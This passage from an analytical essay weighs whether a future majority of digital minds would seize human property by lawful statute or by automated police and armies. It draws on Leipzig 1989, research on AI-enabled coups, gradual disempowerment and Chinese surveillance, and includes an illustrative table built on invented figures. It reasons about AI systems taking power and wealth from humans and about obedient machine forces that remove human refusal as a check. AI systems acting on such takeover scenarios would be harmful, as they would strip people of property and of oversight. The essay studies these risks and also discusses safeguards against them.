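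Their later paper adds "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together, but the stronger party might hide a flaw that the weaker one misses. Alternatively, the weaker party could design the bot and let the stronger one inspect it. This works only if the weaker party can still build a bot capable of enforcing the agreement, so humans would have to do it before digital minds moved too far ahead.

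## Automated police and armies: when force would replace law

Treaty bots would hold both sides to an agreement, but a digital majority could also build automated police and soldiers that served only its own interests. If these were cheap and always obeyed, the majority might see little point in passing laws and waiting for courts before taking human wealth.

### What makes force expensive

Human police and soldiers want wages, and some steal what they seize, as the Soviet brigades did. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) treat both as burdens on a ruler who uses repression, since he must pay his agents and bear the "agency loss" when they pursue their own aims. Agents can also refuse orders. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the researcher Tom Davidson for 80,000 Hours, remarked that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the guns himself.

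The East German government found out how much this matters in Leipzig on Monday 9 October 1989. The day before, its leader, Erich Honecker, had telegraphed regional party chiefs to stop any further "riots" from the outset. According to the historian Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, security troops, soldiers and part-time factory militiamen, and expected up to 50,000 demonstrators. They planned to prevent a march or, if one formed anyway, to split it up, surround the parts and arrest the leaders. Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, recalls that the drivers of armoured trucks had submachine guns with sixty rounds each, and that hospitals had set up emergency beds and stocked thousands of extra units of blood. When he wrote, it was still unclear whether there had been a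 special order to shoot.

More than 70,000 people marched peacefully. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's approval for his men to do no more than protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, then ordered them not to act unless attacked. He had also telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, but by the time Krenz called back, the march had already passed the railway station where the police had meant to break it up. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, however, Hackenberg revoked the order to break up the march on his own authority because nobody could reach Honecker.

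Many of the men had already decided not to take part. Five companies of the factory militia turned out at between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their strength, and the rest had stayed at home or changed sides. Some riot police in Leipzig and Berlin had refused to beat demonstrators, and the opposition paper telegraph (1989) reported on 27 October that nobody knew what had become of them. By then the party had removed Honecker, and the Berlin Wall opened two weeks later.

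Most of the 8,000 were at their posts, so this was not a mutiny under fire. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act. Machines would all have turned up, and the government could have built more of them. But replacing only the men in the street with machines would have left in place Hackenberg and the police chief, who called off the operation.

### Forces that would not refuse

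Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society. AI that could do all of these jobs while obeying one person would end that reliance, and they worry about a state in which nobody at any level could refuse an order. In one of their examples, a military buys robots during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. They say the danger depends on AI far more capable than that of 2025.

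In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American soldiers are now a strong barrier to a coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be. He thinks it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to obey the commander in chief. He also cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Force among humans therefore depends on shared expectations, much as law does in Hadfield and Weingast's account, but force used by robots that simply obeyed would not.

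Carl Shulman described the same danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Democracies survive partly because many of the people needed to carry out a coup would refuse, and AI could replace them. Shulman wants automated forces to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, under rules that a large majority of political factions has approved. Forethought adds that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

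These safeguards would protect humans from robbery but not from laws that took their property. Robots that obeyed the law would stop a gang from taking a human's house, but they would also evict the human if a digital majority had lawfully passed a statute giving the house to someone else. If the safeguards worked, they would push anyone who wanted to take human wealth towards doing it by law.

A digital majority might also staff its police with digital minds that have wishes of their own. An em officer could refuse an order or steal, just as a human could. But if the whole force consisted of recent copies of one officer, they would probably all make the same choice, and a leader in Honecker's position would have either a full militia or none.

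### What rulers do when they need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly to get educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Most people also pay taxes and follow rules without constant coercion, so governments spend less on enforcement. A government that treats its population too badly risks losing the support of its police and soldiers, who come from that population. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the police, all of these reasons would weaken, even if humans kept the vote. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

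Some oil states look after their citizens. In the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population and foreigners do most of the work, yet the citizens receive generous benefits and pay no income tax. But Emirati rulers control the police, and the foreign workers cannot vote. Humans in a digital economy could be in a similar position as long as they controlled the police.

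China offers some evidence on how governments behave when control becomes easier. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines the Golden Shield Project, a police system that combines population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. Some counties had the system by 2005 and others got it later, so Xu could compare how their budgets changed. Security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the early counties, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending still grew there, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere.

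The project's second phase added street cameras. Counties that tried them early detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it cannot tell its determined opponents from its mild critics. Once it can identify the determined ones, it can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

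The study's spending figures end in 2007. The early counties were in areas that the ministry had praised for their work on the project, so their police may already have been keener. Xu found similar trends in both groups of counties beforehand, which partly answers this concern. The difference in prisoners had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide. The study is also about political control, not property. Still, it is the closest thing to a test of the claim that governments spend less on keeping people content when they can control them more cheaply.

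Technology also helps people organize against a government, and Dragu and Lupu built a model to see which effect is stronger. In the model, a government chooses how hard to work at preventing opposition, an opposition group chooses how hard to work at organizing, and new technology makes both easier. More organizing gives the government more reason to repress, but more repression gives the opposition less reason to organize. As a result, new technology in the model increases repression on balance and makes it succeed more often.

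Dragu and Lupu point out that police might then shoot fewer protesters because fewer protests started. Human owners under a digital majority might never assemble a crowd like Leipzig's, and they could lose their property with little visible violence.

### Weapons and policing in late 2026

Weapons that choose their own targets already exist. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, after AI identified the targets. Such drones also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will lead to the complete replacement of human targeting.

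The rules for autonomous weapons are far behind the technology. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reported in November, just before a United Nations conference on these weapons in Geneva, that no proper legal framework governed them. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

But armies still need people to build, supply, launch and repair these drones. Police forces use cameras and software to find suspects, but human officers make arrests and carry out evictions. Every government still depends on people who could refuse to take part, like those who stayed at home in Leipzig.

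### The comparison with automated officials

The earlier formula for a taker's net gain used invented figures and, with 100 units of wealth at stake, gave 55 for law and 10 for force. The next table, also based on invented figures, shows how automation might change those results.

| | Law, human officials | Force, automated | Law, automated | Force, automated, with law's trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
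| Usable share | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Delay discount | 0.85 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Proceeds | 68 | 95 | 93.1 | 95 |
| Enforcement cost | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust cost | 8 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Net gain | 55 | 68 | 84.1 | 85 |

With automation, the net gain from force rises from 10 to 68. Most of the increase comes from the larger usable share, because machines find more of the wealth, break less of it and steal none. Less than a third comes from savings on guards.

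Automated force therefore beats courts with human staff. But a majority that can automate its police can presumably automate its tax offices and courts as well, and in this example law then comes out 16 units ahead. Force overtakes automated law only if the trust cost of force drops from 25 to below 8.9, barely more than that of law.

Legal delay could still make force more profitable than law. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, automated law would remain more profitable than automated force if the legal procedure took less than about four years. For a taker that could double its money every month, the limit would be about nine days, assuming that the humans' assets did not grow in the meantime. Automated courts might well be that fast, especially if the law gave humans only an hour to respond.

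### Conditions that would favour force

Five conditions would make open force more attractive to a digital majority:

- It needs no human cooperation.
- Digital minds run the property registers.
- Humans cannot retaliate or destroy what they own.
- No outside power protects humans.
- Digital minds are confident that the taking will stop at humans.

If digital minds needed no human cooperation, humans could not protect themselves by striking or refusing to process orders. Anyone taking human wealth would also have less need for procedures that persuade owners to help, such as the declarations that German Jews filled in. But legal seizure would get easier too, because no human clerk or judge could obstruct it.

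Control of the registers also makes it easier to take wealth by either law or force. A digital registrar could transfer every human's shares in an afternoon, with or without a statute, and would need violence only if a former owner refused to leave his house. The main difference between law and force would then be whether other owners could read a rule that explained the change. Without such a rule, they might reasonably wonder whether the registrar would delete their entries next.

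Humans who could retaliate or wreck their property might deter a seizure. If that failed, the same threat would give the taker a reason to prefer force, because passing a law gives owners time to act. Suppose advance notice let humans destroy enough property to cut the usable share under automated law from 0.95 to 0.75. The net gain from law would fall to 64.5, below the 68 from a surprise seizure by force. Soviet officials faced this kind of destruction when peasants slaughtered their cattle during collectivization.

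An outside protector gives takers a reason to produce a statute and a court judgment, as the Yukos case showed. The protector could be another country or a rival group of digital minds that had invested in human companies. Without a protector, takers would have one less reason to use law, but they would still want to avoid frightening each other.

The choice between law and force therefore depends mostly on whether digital minds are confident that only humans will have their wealth taken, since this largely determines how much the seizure would damage trust. A published rule that names only humans could give them that confidence. If machines simply started emptying houses, digital minds would not have it unless someone had announced a rule first, which would already make the seizure partly legal.

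Automated police could also make digital owners more nervous than human police would. Machines that evict humans without question would evict digital minds just as readily if their commander ordered it. In the example, automated force would be worse than law with human officials if this loss of trust cost more than 38.

The main exception is the case that worries Davidson and his co-authors, in which one leader or a small group controls all the machines and no longer needs anyone else to invest or cooperate. Frightening other digital minds would then do the rulers very little harm. They could take human property openly, and most of the digital majority would be almost as defenceless as the humans. This seems the most plausible way for open force to replace law. A faction that controlled only some of the machines might also choose force if everyone else paid for the machines, as taxpayers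 paid for the army on the American frontier.

### Dividing the proceeds

Takers who no longer needed law to seize human property might still need it to settle ownership among themselves, as the Ottoman government did once the deportations had begun. Digital minds would have to decide who got the land beside a power station, and anyone lending against that land would want to know that the borrower owned it.

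Automated armies could make such disputes more dangerous by making it cheaper to fight. By Anderson and McChesney's reasoning, rival takers would then avoid fighting only if they could also settle claims very cheaply, which automated courts and registers could make possible.

A single leader could skip all this and hand out property by order. Copies of one mind might not quarrel much either, at least until their experiences made them different. But a majority made up of many independent minds would need courts and registers for its own affairs anyway, so using them against humans would take little extra effort. One statute could take the land and assign it to new owners. A majority in a hurry might seize the land first and legislate later, but it would then have to deal with whoever had already moved in, as Bürckel had to with the commissars in Vienna.
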